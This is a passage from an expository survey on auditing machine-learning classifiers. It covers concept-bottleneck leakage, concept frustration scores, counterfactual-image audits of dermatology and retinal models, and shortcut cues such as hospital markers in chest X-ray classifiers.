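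The most direct remedy is to round every score to yes or no and train the two parts independently. Parisini and colleagues treat such "hard" models as free of leakage by construction. Mahinpei and colleagues were less sure, because they found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a lot of information about the images. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, found that hard models leak less than models with continuous scores but are often less accurate and harder to train. A milder option is to penalise leakage during training. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), this reduced task leakage by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145, and the model also detected concepts more accurately.

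Espinosa Zarlenga objects to the goal of removing all leakage. If the list is incomplete, a model without leakage has to be inaccurate, and some leakage is "benign", meaning that an expert's corrections still improve the predictions. Training can encourage benign leakage by also penalising errors that remain when every concept has its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems overstated, because the output of a strict bottleneck depends only on the listed concepts, so an overseer can follow how the model reached a prediction even when the prediction is wrong. With benign leakage, the overseer gets better answers but cannot see what some of them are based on. Parisini and colleagues cite an extreme case, in which a design that represents each concept by a long vector instead of one score identified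 birds about as well after its developers removed up to 90% of the concepts.

### The flatworlder

A missing concept can also distort how the listed concepts relate to one another. *Concept frustration*, which Parisini and others published in March 2026, illustrates this with a "flatworlder", who navigates the Earth by distance to the North and South Poles. The flatworlder expects that getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both, which makes no sense to someone without a concept of depth.

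In this example the two distances are negatively related to each other, and depth is negatively related to both. The relations with depth alone would suggest that the distances rise and fall together, since both shrink as depth grows. Parisini and colleagues say that two known concepts, 1 and 2, and a hidden one, 3, form a frustrated triplet when

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{13}\, S_{23}) ,$$

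where $Z_{12}$ is the similarity between the known concepts, and $S_{13}$ and $S_{23}$ are their similarities to the hidden one. For the flatworlder, the left side is negative and the right side is positive. The term comes from the physics of magnets, where three magnets cannot all point in opposite directions to one another. Frustrated concepts are not impossible in that way, because three quantities can all be mildly negatively correlated. They are surprising only to someone who doesn't know about the third.

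An overseer has no labels for a hidden concept, so Parisini and colleagues look for one among the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each pair of known concepts, they pick the feature with the largest $|S_{13} S_{23}|$ among those that form a frustrated triplet with the pair, and record that value. The average over all pairs is a frustration score between 0 and 1.

### Similarity weighted by the task

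Each known concept and each autoencoder feature corresponds to a direction in the model's representation. The usual way to compare two directions is by the angle between them, but this ignores whether either one matters to the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore train an unrestricted classifier on the same representation and use it to weight the comparison. Let $p(a)$ be the classifier's probability of a positive outcome for the representation $a$, and let $g(a)$ be the gradient of its log-odds, which shows how small changes to $a$ affect the prediction. The similarity between directions $q$ and $d$ is based on the average of

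$$p(a)\,\big(1 - p(a)\big)\,\big(g(a)^{\top} q\big)\big(g(a)^{\top} d\big) ,$$

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Two directions count as similar if moving along either one pushes the prediction the same way. The average covers only inputs with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, where the classifier is unsure and small changes matter most. This weighting is a form of Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a probability is to a change.

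The researchers tested the score on 50 simulated round worlds and 50 flat ones, in which a model had to predict whether a treasure lay within a certain distance. The score averaged 0.20 on the round worlds and 0.13 on the flat ones. This difference was statistically reliable, while ordinary angles showed no reliable difference. But the flat worlds averaged 0.13 even though depth has no relation to the two distances there, so an overseer couldn't treat a positive score alone as a sign of a hidden concept.

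The frustration score also cannot detect missing concepts when the unrestricted classifier is linear. In that case, $g(a)$ is the same for every input, so every similarity is exactly 1 or −1. The two sides of the sign condition then always agree, and the score is zero.

### How much accuracy a hidden concept costs

Parisini and colleagues also prove a theorem about the best accuracy that a classifier can reach from the known concepts alone. They assume that the concepts follow a joint normal distribution and that the outcome is positive when a weighted sum of them, plus random noise, exceeds zero. The best accuracy is then

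$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan \sqrt{\frac{\phi^{\top} B_{kk}\, \phi}{\psi_u^{\top} B_{\text{temp}}\, \psi_u + \sigma_y^2}} , \qquad \phi = \psi_k + B_{kk}^{-1} B_{ku}\, \psi_u .$$

The vectors $\psi_k$ and $\psi_u$ hold the weights of the known and unknown concepts in the sum. $B_{kk}$ holds the covariances among the known concepts, and $B_{ku}$ holds those between known and unknown concepts. $B_{\text{temp}}$ holds the variation in the unknown concepts that the known ones cannot predict. The noise has variance $\sigma_y^2$.

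The proof splits the weighted sum into a part that the known concepts predict and an independent remainder. The best classifier outputs the sign of the predictable part, and it is wrong whenever the remainder reverses that sign. For two independent normal variables, the chance of no reversal depends only on the ratio of their standard deviations, which is the square root in the formula.

Take one known and one unknown concept, both with a weight of 1. Let the known concept have a variance of 1, and let the residual variance of the unknown concept and the variance of the noise both be 0.5. If the covariance between the concepts is $b$, the denominator is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ and the numerator is

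$$(1 + b)^2 = 1 + 2b + b^2 .$$

The 1 is the signal from the known concept alone. The term $2b$ is positive if the unknown concept reinforces this signal and negative if it works against it. The term $b^2$ is the information about the unknown concept that the known one provides. For a classifier that uses both concepts, the residual 0.5 also counts as signal and only the noise remains in the denominator, so the ratio is $\big((1+b)^2 + 0.5\big) / 0.5$.

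| Covariance $b$ | Accuracy from the known concept | Accuracy from both concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 81% | 87% | 6 points |
| 0 | 75% | 83% | 8 points |
| −0.5 | 65% | 78% | 13 points |

With a negative covariance, a high value of the known concept tends to come with a low value of the unknown one, and the two partly cancel in the outcome. The whole task gets harder, but the restricted classifier loses more accuracy. The example shows how an unknown concept that works against a known one can lower accuracy, but it cannot show frustration, because the triplet condition needs two known concepts. The effect also depends on the weights. If the unknown concept had a weight of −1, a covariance of −0.5 would raise the restricted classifier's accuracy to 81%.

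### Synthetic datasets

To test the idea with trained models, Parisini and colleagues generated 600 datasets with 50 concepts each and gave the bottleneck between 10 and 40 of the concepts in each dataset. In a third of the datasets, the hidden concepts were independent of the given ones. In another third, the hidden concepts fit the relations among the given ones, and in the rest they contradicted those relations.

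The bottlenecks averaged 78.3% accuracy with independent hidden concepts, 71.8% with consistent ones and 69.9% with frustrating ones. The frustration score rose in the same order, from 0.016 to 0.028 to 0.037. Unrestricted classifiers scored about 94% in all three conditions, so the tasks with frustrating concepts were not harder in themselves.

These results support the theory less than they seem to. Consistent hidden concepts lowered accuracy by more than six points, and frustration lowered it by only about two more. The theorem doesn't obviously explain either drop. The term for reinforcement or opposition, which is supposed to account for most of the effect, did not differ reliably between the consistent and frustrated datasets (p = 0.74), because the researchers chose the task weights at random. The bottlenecks learned the known concepts much less accurately when the hidden ones were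 correlated with them, and this may account for more of the loss. The scores are also hard to interpret. In data of this kind, the gradient of an ideal unrestricted classifier always points the same way, so the blind spot would apply and the score would be zero in every condition. The measured differences must come from how the trained classifiers fell short of that ideal.

### Sarcastic headlines, gulls and terns

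One test on real data was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive sentiment and negative sentiment as the known concepts. These two are inversely related, but both rise with the intensity of sentiment, which was the hidden concept. The other test was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, which tend to occur together. The hidden concept was a solid wing pattern, which is more common in birds with white upperparts and less common in birds with a gull-like shape.

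For each task, Parisini and colleagues trained one bottleneck on the two known concepts and another on all three. They repeated this on ten overlapping splits of the data and compared the frustration between those two concepts. Adding the third concept reduced the average frustration from 0.045 to 0.005 for sarcasm and from 0.068 to 0.006 for the birds (p = 0.0488 for both). With ten pairs of results, their statistical test can produce only certain p-values, and 0.0488 is the highest one below the usual threshold of 0.05. In the sarcasm test, a few splits produced most of the average drop, and the median difference was only 0.003. Accuracy rose from 73% to 81% for sarcasm and from 64% to 76% for the birds, but neither gain was statistically significant (p = 0.058 and 0.097).

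The researchers also chose each hidden concept in advance, knowing that it formed a frustrated triplet. The tests therefore show that adding a suitable concept can reduce frustration, but not that the score can help anyone find a concept they don't already have. An overseer who found a high score would have an unnamed direction in the representation, and would still have to work out what it stands for and perhaps learn a new word for it. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that the theory assumes linear relations and normal distributions, and that real representations may be more complex.

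### Concepts learned from reward

Concept bottlenecks need people to label the concepts. Some developers avoid this by giving a system rules that mention named concepts and letting it learn what the names mean from whether its decisions succeed. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe a possible failure in a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. The system may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, because both require it to stop. This confusion would not affect its driving until someone reused the concepts in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

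In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Atari games using rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". A small network used the player's position relative to the ladder to calculate how true "left of a ladder" was. Training adjusted the network to earn more reward and to match more closely a generic definition of "left" that a language model had written.

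In a simplified version of the game *Kangaroo*, the best of these agents averaged 3,625 points, nearly as many as an agent with concepts written by experts (3,683). Yet Shindo and colleagues also found agents that earned reasonable rewards with systematically wrong concepts. Some applied "left of a ladder" and "right of a ladder" to ladders on a different platform. Others had a concept of "on a ladder" that was biased towards the top platform, even for ladders further down, probably because reaching the top brought a large reward. These errors typically appeared when training did too little to keep the concepts close to the language model's definitions.

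Agents did better as their concepts moved away from the generic definitions, so a stronger pull toward those definitions is only a partial answer. In *Kangaroo*, "left of a ladder" is useful only if it also means on the same platform. In a skiing game, "left of a flag" has to apply before the player reaches the flag, while there is still time to steer. An overseer therefore has to tell sensible adaptations from mistakes, and the reward isn't enough to distinguish them. Shindo and colleagues could distinguish them by drawing each concept as a heat map over the screen, which was possible because each concept depended on only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects.

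## Medical audits in which experts read altered images

Concept bottlenecks are rare in medical practice. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, had not come across one in clinical use. Overseers who want to know which cues a medical classifier uses therefore usually have to work them out after it is trained.

### Where a classifier looks

The standard tool for this is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each region of an image according to how much it influenced the prediction. One way to compute one is to blank out small patches of the image in many combinations and record how the output changes. If the heatmap of a skin photograph highlights a mole, the classifier may have used the mole's darkness, its outline or the number of colours in it, and the heatmap would look much the same in each case. A heatmap would help even less if the classifier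 relied on a pink tint across the whole photograph, because the tint has no particular location.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) tried three kinds of heatmap on skin-lesion classifiers. The heatmaps showed only that a classifier might be focusing on the lesion, and the three kinds did not always agree even on that. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) describe the same limit. A heatmap shows the "where" of an important feature but not the "what", such as its texture, shape or size.

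Both teams instead used counterfactual images, which are copies of a real image altered to change the classifier's prediction. If making a mole paler changes the prediction from "malignant" to "benign", the mole's darkness probably influenced the original prediction. An expert can compare the two images and describe what differs, which is much closer to ordinary clinical work than reading a heatmap.

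### Training a generator against a classifier

DeGrave and colleagues made their counterfactual images with a generator, a network that takes a photograph $x$ and a target score $c$ and returns an altered photograph $G(x, c)$. They left the classifier $f$ unchanged and trained the generator to minimise

$$L_{\text{real}} + 3\,L_{\text{rec}} + L_f .$$

The last term, $L_f$, measures how far the classifier's score for the altered photograph, $f(G(x,c))$, is from the target. The middle term measures how badly the generator recovers the original photograph from the altered copy and the original score. This discourages needless changes. The first term depends on a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator lowers this term by making images that the discriminator classifies as real.

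DeGrave and colleagues chose the weight of 3 by judgement, lowering it from the 100 that the method's inventors had used until they could see the differences between the altered copies. The images therefore show whether a cue raises or lowers the score, but the size of the visible change depends partly on how large it had to be for people to notice it.

For each photograph, the generator made one copy that the classifier should score as clearly benign and one that it should score as clearly malignant. In one example, a smartphone app scored the original lesion 0.82, the benign copy 0.08 and the malignant copy 0.94, where any score above 0.5 counts as malignant. The two copies differed in the lesion's pigmentation and in the brown dots on the surrounding skin.

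A generator can also change features that the classifier ignores. In the original method, the discriminator compared each altered image with real photographs that had the target score, which rewarded the generator for copying anything typical of those photographs. DeGrave and colleagues tested this with a classifier trained on images without a red dot in the corner. They added a red dot to every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The original method changed the dot along with the lesion, which could have led an auditor to conclude that the classifier used the dot. When the researchers revised the discriminator to check only whether an image resembled real photographs in general, the new generator did not change the dot.

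### Five skin-lesion classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers on distinguishing melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. DeepDerm is a reconstruction of a well-known academic classifier. ModelDerm 2018 is also academic, and a later version has European approval. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller imitation of the system that won a 2020 competition.

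The researchers used 889 ordinary clinical photographs and 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that reveals deeper layers of the skin. For each of the five classifiers, they trained a separate generator on each set, ten in all. They used a third set of 282 photographs, with varied skin tones and biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, only to measure accuracy. None of the classifiers performed satisfactorily on it.

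Before asking anyone to name a cue, the researchers kept an image only if, for all five classifiers, its two copies fell on the correct sides of the threshold and neither of two dermatologists saw serious visual flaws. Of the images that passed, they used 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs, which made 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Using the same images for every classifier made the comparison fair, but limited it to images that every generator could alter cleanly.

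### How two dermatologists named the changes

Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the pairs independently. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which copy was the "malignant" one. For each pair, they first chose the image more likely to show a melanoma. Then they listed every feature that visibly differed and recorded which image had more of it.

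At first the dermatologists described the differences in their own words. After each had done 100 pairs, the team grouped similar phrases under a common label. For example, "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" both became "prominence of skin grooves". The dermatologists could then choose labels from a menu or type new ones. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

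The two experts usually agreed on whether a cue was present and in which direction it moved the score, but not on how often it occurred. DeGrave therefore advises against reading much into the exact frequencies, which also depend on how many photographs a cue could apply to and which changes the generator can easily make. A cue that appears in 40% of a classifier's pairs is not necessarily twice as influential as one that appears in 20%.

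The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers about which image of a pair looked more malignant, but their agreement with ModelDerm on dermoscopic images was worse than chance. ModelDerm's developers had trained it only on clinical photographs. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both sets of images, although other classifiers were more accurate. An overseer who chose the classifier that seemed to judge lesions most like a dermatologist would not have chosen the most accurate one.

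### Expected and undesirable cues

The dermatologists noted darker pigmentation of the lesion in most pairs, and it was the most common difference for every classifier on both kinds of image. It nearly always raised the malignancy score, as it would raise a dermatologist's suspicion, though ModelDerm on dermoscopic images was again the exception. More colours in the lesion, another familiar sign, typically went with a malignant prediction, as did irregular pigment networks for three of the classifiers. A blue-white veil over the lesion, a recognised sign of melanoma, was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC.

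The skin around the lesion also affected the scores, and here the classifiers differed more. Prominent texture in the background skin moved Scanoma and ModelDerm towards "benign". Hair was usually associated with benign predictions in dermoscopic images but could be associated with malignant ones in clinical photographs. A pinker background raised some classifiers' malignancy scores and lowered others'. DeGrave and colleagues considered this dependence on colour balance almost certainly undesirable, since it probably came from differences in how people had taken or processed the photographs.

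Some background cues are harder to judge. Hair and skin texture can indicate where on the body a lesion is, which might be useful. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior researchers, suggested instead that a classifier's training set may have happened to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why hair sometimes raised the score, but not why hair usually lowered it in dermoscopic images.

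Brown spots on the background skin are not in any established guideline for diagnosing melanoma, but they may reflect sun exposure, which is a risk factor. DeGrave's dissertation cites a separate study that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around benign moles. The spots may therefore be a legitimate sign. But classifiers used them differently, and for some the spots lowered the malignancy score.

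### Testing a cue directly

For most of the cues the dermatologists had named, nobody could reliably change the cue alone to check whether a classifier's score moved as expected. For example, no available tool could add an irregular pigment network without altering something else. Colour was easier to change, and DeGrave and colleagues tinted all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a range of hues and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's, which matched what the dermatologists had noted. The largest average change for any classifier and tint was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

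In the clinical photographs, darker background skin was the second most common difference overall, and it consistently went with malignant predictions. But the label "darker background" covered several different changes. Sometimes the skin was darker only around the edge of the lesion, which made the lesion look bigger. Sometimes a shadow had deepened, and sometimes all the skin was darker.

That last change could mean that a classifier rates lesions on dark skin as more dangerous, or that it reacts to dim lighting, and the generator may not separate the two. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying, because camera makers have often tuned exposure and colour for light skin. The dissertation describes three ways of changing the brightness of the photographs. They gave quite different results, so the cause remained unclear even though the dermatologists' label described the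 change accurately.

### Eight tasks and a mixed panel

Lang and colleagues, most of them at Google, applied a similar idea to eight tasks across three types of image: photographs of the front of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. Their method has four stages.

They first trained a classifier for each task. They then trained a generator, StylEx, to reproduce the images so that the classifier gave each copy the same score as the original. This forces the generator to represent whatever details affect the score. StylEx describes an image by a long list of numbers, each ideally controlling one visual property.

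In the third stage, a program raised and lowered each number in turn and measured how much the classifier's predicted probability changed. It ranked the numbers by how often changing them moved that probability by more than 0.15. In the final stage, a panel viewed animations of the top-ranked changes, one change at a time, whereas DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists had to disentangle several differences within each pair.

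The panel included clinicians, engineers and social scientists, with an ophthalmologist for the eye images and a chest radiologist for the X-rays. Members discussed each cue until they agreed. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary with the same title, list the four categories used: known associations, associations already in the literature that might deserve a statistical check, possible discoveries, and probable confounding or other bias.

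Six of the panel's members were among the paper's authors, and a consensus does not show how often the members would have chosen the same name independently. The panel had one advantage over two dermatologists, because someone who studies how hospitals work may think of an explanation that a clinician would miss.

| Image | Task | AUC | Some of the cues that raised the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
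| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.873 | Spoke-like opacities, dimmer red reflex |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.791 | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye, more eyeliner |
| Front of the eye | Poor glucose control | 0.702 | Paler eyelid margin, thinner ring around the cornea |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.939 | More visible choroidal vessels |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.778 | Narrower arterioles |
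| Retina | Smoking | 0.708 | Wider veins |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.969 | Enlarged left ventricle, wider centre of the chest |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.961 | More conspicuous bones, lower collarbones |

Lang and colleagues say they applied the method to classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, to make sure each had learned something worth showing. The classifier for low haemoglobin just about meets this standard, but those for poor glucose control, smoking and high blood pressure clearly do not. A classifier with an AUC of 0.70 ranks a random patient with the condition below a random patient without it three times in ten. The images can still show which cues such a classifier uses, but those cues are less informative about the condition.

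Clinicians would expect many of the cues, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged heart. These served as positive controls, since a method that missed them would be unlikely to find subtler ones.

### Eyeliner and eyelids

Fainter blood vessels on the white of the eye raised the low-haemoglobin classifier's prediction, which fits the known biology. Thicker and denser eyeliner also raised it, but eyeliner was plainly a confounder. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the eyeliner change also made the classifier more likely to predict that the patient was female.

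An invented example shows how eyeliner could predict low haemoglobin without being linked to it among women. Suppose half the patients are women, 12% of women and 4% of men have low haemoglobin, and half the women but none of the men wear eyeliner. If eyeliner has no connection with haemoglobin among women, 12% of the people wearing it will have low haemoglobin. One third of the other patients are women, so the rate among them is

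$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 12\% + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 4\% \approx 6.7\% .$$

Eyeliner would then nearly double the apparent risk, and the effect would disappear in a comparison of women only. Lang and colleagues concluded that developers would need to address this confounding before anyone considered using such a classifier.

The most interesting possible discovery was a link between eyelid pallor and poor glucose control. A paler eyelid margin raised the predicted chance of a high HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months. The panel suggested that the pallor might be a subtle sign of disease in the meibomian glands, which secrete oil along the eyelid and cause trouble more often in people with diabetes. It also listed other possible explanations, including medication, irritants, hygiene and makeup. This cue came from the classifier with the lowest AUC of the eight, and Lang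 and colleagues say it would not justify using eyelid pallor alone as a screening test.

The same classifier also predicted a lower chance of a high HbA1c when the pale ring around the cornea was thicker, although a thicker ring is a sign of age and HbA1c tends to rise with age. The panel attributed this to the source of the photographs, a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, which would have left older patients who were healthier than usual. If so, the classifier had learned a pattern created by one programme's referrals, and in other settings a thicker ring might go with a higher HbA1c.

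### Cues for sex and race

The classifier that predicted sex from the retina became more confident that a patient was male when the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, were easier to see. Earlier research suggested the opposite. The panel thought that the men and women in this dataset might differ in short-sightedness or eye pigmentation, either of which could affect how visible the vessels are. Expert knowledge was useful here mainly because it conflicted with the image. Without it, the panel might have accepted the cue as a straightforward fact about male eyes.

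Other researchers had found that classifiers can predict a patient's race from X-rays, and Lang and colleagues looked for cues that might explain how. More conspicuous bones made the classifier more likely to predict that a patient was Black. This could reflect higher average bone density, but the panel would not call the difference biological, because environment, nutrition and other unmeasured factors also affect bone. Greater volume in the upper lungs made that prediction less likely, and the panel thought this was probably a confounder.

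The link between collarbone position and predicted race probably also came from the makeup of the dataset. Collarbones look higher in X-rays that staff take from the front with a portable machine, usually at the bedside. Since Black patients in the United States have higher rates of hospital admission, the panel expected high collarbones to raise the prediction of Black race, but they lowered it. A possible explanation was that the dataset contained relatively more White patients among these X-rays. According to Lang and Cole-Lewis, the team checked the records and found that it did. This makes the explanation more plausible, though Lang and colleagues still called for further investigation.

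### Overexposed or underexposed?

The name of a cue can remain uncertain even after a panel has discussed it, as happened with one cue in the abnormality classifier. Lang and colleagues write in their abstract that underexposed X-rays raised the prediction of an abnormality. In the results section, they attribute this effect to overexposed X-rays and explain that these were darker images. They refer to low exposure again in the discussion.

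The confusion may come from photography, since underexposure makes a photograph darker but an X-ray film paler. A radiologist who relied on the abstract would look for the problem in the wrong films. The panel's hypothesis, that the cue reflects the more variable quality of portable X-rays of sicker patients, could be right under either wording. But anyone who wanted to correct the exposure would first have to check the images to see which way to adjust it.

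The skin audit had a milder version of the same problem. In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues attributed one of Scanoma's false alarms partly to a lack of "prominent skin grooves or reticulation" in the background. For the same image and classifier, the dissertation attributes the error to a lack of reticulation, a net-like pattern, and no longer mentions grooves.

### What the design can miss

A counterfactual image is better evidence than a correlation between a cue and a prediction, because it shows that changing the image changes the prediction. But the generator determines what changes, and it may merge properties that usually occur together, as it apparently did with skin tone and lighting. StylEx is designed to give each property its own number, but one number could still control both eyeliner and something near it. In principle, a generator could also make a change too faint to see, and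 the experts would then attribute the new prediction to the visible changes.

The generator may also leave cues out, so the classifier may use a cue that never appears in the altered images. DeGrave warns that generators of this type struggle with large changes of shape, so they may rarely alter a lesion's size, although size is one of the standard warning signs of melanoma. The skin audit revealed little about features rare in the photographs, such as sutures, or about how cues combine. StylEx works best on standardised images and can struggle with varied backgrounds and poses, which are common in photographs of skin.

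Retraining a generator from scratch is a partial check, because cues that change with every run reflect the generator more than the classifier. When DeGrave and colleagues retrained the generator for Scanoma, the same main differences appeared again, such as darker pigmentation and more colours. However, retraining cannot reveal cues that all generators of the same design miss.

The experts who read the images can also limit which features an audit finds. Traynis (2023), a member of Lang and colleagues' panel, argues in *Explaining counterfactual images*, a commentary on the skin audit, that using physicians to identify medically meaningful features makes such audits easier. The same expertise may direct their attention to familiar features. DeGrave notes that a specialist in dermoscopy may concentrate on the patterns that dermoscopists learn to look for. Letting the dermatologists write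 freely reduced this problem, because they could report features that no diagnostic checklist contains, such as a pink tint or a blurred image, but they still could not report what they did not notice.

Lang and colleagues had a related difficulty. Their experts could sometimes easily see a change in the animations but could not clearly describe or explain it. These changes were probably the closest either audit came to a cue outside the experts' vocabulary. An audit that reports named cues can easily leave out such changes because it has no obvious place for them.

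Even when experts name a property accurately, three questions remain: whether the classifier responds to that property or to something that only accompanies it, whether the property is associated with the condition among real patients, and whether any such association comes from a confounder. Changing only the named property, as with the tinted images, can answer the first question. DeGrave describes a more direct test, in which investigators drew surgical ink on patients' skin and compared a skin-cancer classifier's output before and after. The other two questions require measurements on patients. Lang and colleagues therefore present their cues as hypotheses and do not claim to have established causes.

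### Audits since 2025

Newer generators make more realistic images, which should be easier for experts to read. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* used a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise, to add or remove signs of diabetic eye disease. Doctors already know these signs, so the result is more like Lang and colleagues' positive controls than a search for unexpected cues.

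*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) questions whether the altered images need to be realistic. Its method starts with an image that the classifier labels healthy, finds similar images, and inserts the parts that determined the classifier's output for them until the prediction changes to "diseased". The paper argues that an auditor wants to understand the classifier's decision rather than the disease. This seems right but incomplete. The method avoids relying on what a generator has learned about how natural images look, but the less an image resembles a scan of a possible patient, the less an expert's training will help in naming what changed.

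Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which do not require altered images. *MedSAE* (2025) applies them to MedCLIP, a model that relates medical images to text. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied them to general-purpose medical image models and had a language model name the features. Ten features preserved up to 87.8% of the performance on later tasks. The team could also search for images by describing them in clinical language.

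This could make naming take far less effort than 24 hours of a dermatologist's work, but it doesn't make the names more reliable. A language model may give a plausible-sounding name to a feature that a specialist would hesitate to name. As with a probe, the features also show only what the representation contains, not what a particular diagnostic classifier uses.

*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models that diagnose patients from written records. Clinicians judged whether the evidence behind a diagnosis was plausible, and the researchers then removed or rewrote suspicious evidence and scored the same candidate diagnoses again. In one case, removing a family history that named the disease itself, myasthenia gravis, sharply reduced two models' preference for that diagnosis. Removing information about the skin strengthened the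 intended diagnosis in a hernia case and an influenza case, where skin signs should matter little, but weakened it in a case of lupus, which often affects the skin.

Another suspicious cue, that the patient had not travelled, mattered less. In some cases, the analysis suggested that a model had given this cue a lot of weight. When the researchers tested these cases, strong changes occurred in 11.6% of them, only modestly more often than in the controls. An overseer who read the analysis without running the test could easily have overestimated how much the models relied on travel history.

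## Medical signals that experts cannot see

Experts who read altered images can report only the changes they notice. Other researchers look for unwanted cues by studying how a model behaves, so nobody has to describe the cues. They test a classifier at a hospital that supplied none of its training data, delete information from the images to see whether the classifier still works, or train a network to predict something that the images should not reveal.

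The results can support two claims that are easy to confuse: that a network can extract a signal, such as the patient's hospital, from an image, and that a diagnostic model relies on that signal. A network trained to recognise hospitals could do so perfectly even if a pneumonia classifier trained on the same images did not use the hospital.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a pneumonia classifier on images from the first two. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

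The higher score was misleading. Within each hospital, the same classifier reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It did better on the pooled images because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Roughly 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and roughly 80% of the others came from NIH. Consider a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. The AUC of a two-level rule like this is the average of the share of positive cases it ranks high and the share of negative cases it ranks low:

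$$\frac{0.92 + 0.80}{2} = 0.86 .$$

Zech and colleagues tried such a rule, which ignores the X-rays altogether, and measured 0.861.

The classifier trained on pooled data scored higher in Indiana than classifiers trained on NIH images alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai images alone (0.756), so its drop there doesn't mean that pooling made it worse. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so all three figures are imprecise.

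To test whether the images revealed which hospital they came from, the researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side made this easy, but the network could also identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions, on average.

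This shows only that a network can identify which hospital an image came from. To test whether pneumonia classifiers rely on that information, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
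|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the classifiers did better on images from familiar hospitals but no better on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that they used the hospital to diagnose pneumonia, regardless of which marks in the image identified the hospital.

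### COVID-19 at new hospitals

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 classifiers on data in which every positive X-ray came from one collection and every negative one from another. Any systematic difference between the collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In a 2021 study, DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee rebuilt such a dataset, taking the positive images largely from published figures and other online sources and the negative ones from NIH. A network trained on it had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same collections but 0.76 on images from other hospitals. They expected fewer problems with a second dataset, whose images all came from one region, but the AUC of a network trained on it fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on images from other hospitals.

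The researchers checked several other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks might have been less prone to picking up incidental cues, but their gap was no smaller. The disease might also have looked different in the two datasets, since published figures tend to show clear cases, while the second dataset's labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap persisted when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Heatmaps and generated images pointed to the side markers and the edges of the films, along with some changes in the lungs that could be real disease.

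These checks matter because a drop in performance has many possible causes. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from the same institution, collected over different but overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on one and 0.67 on the other, a difference that a change of hospital cannot explain.

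### Race in images that no longer look like X-rays

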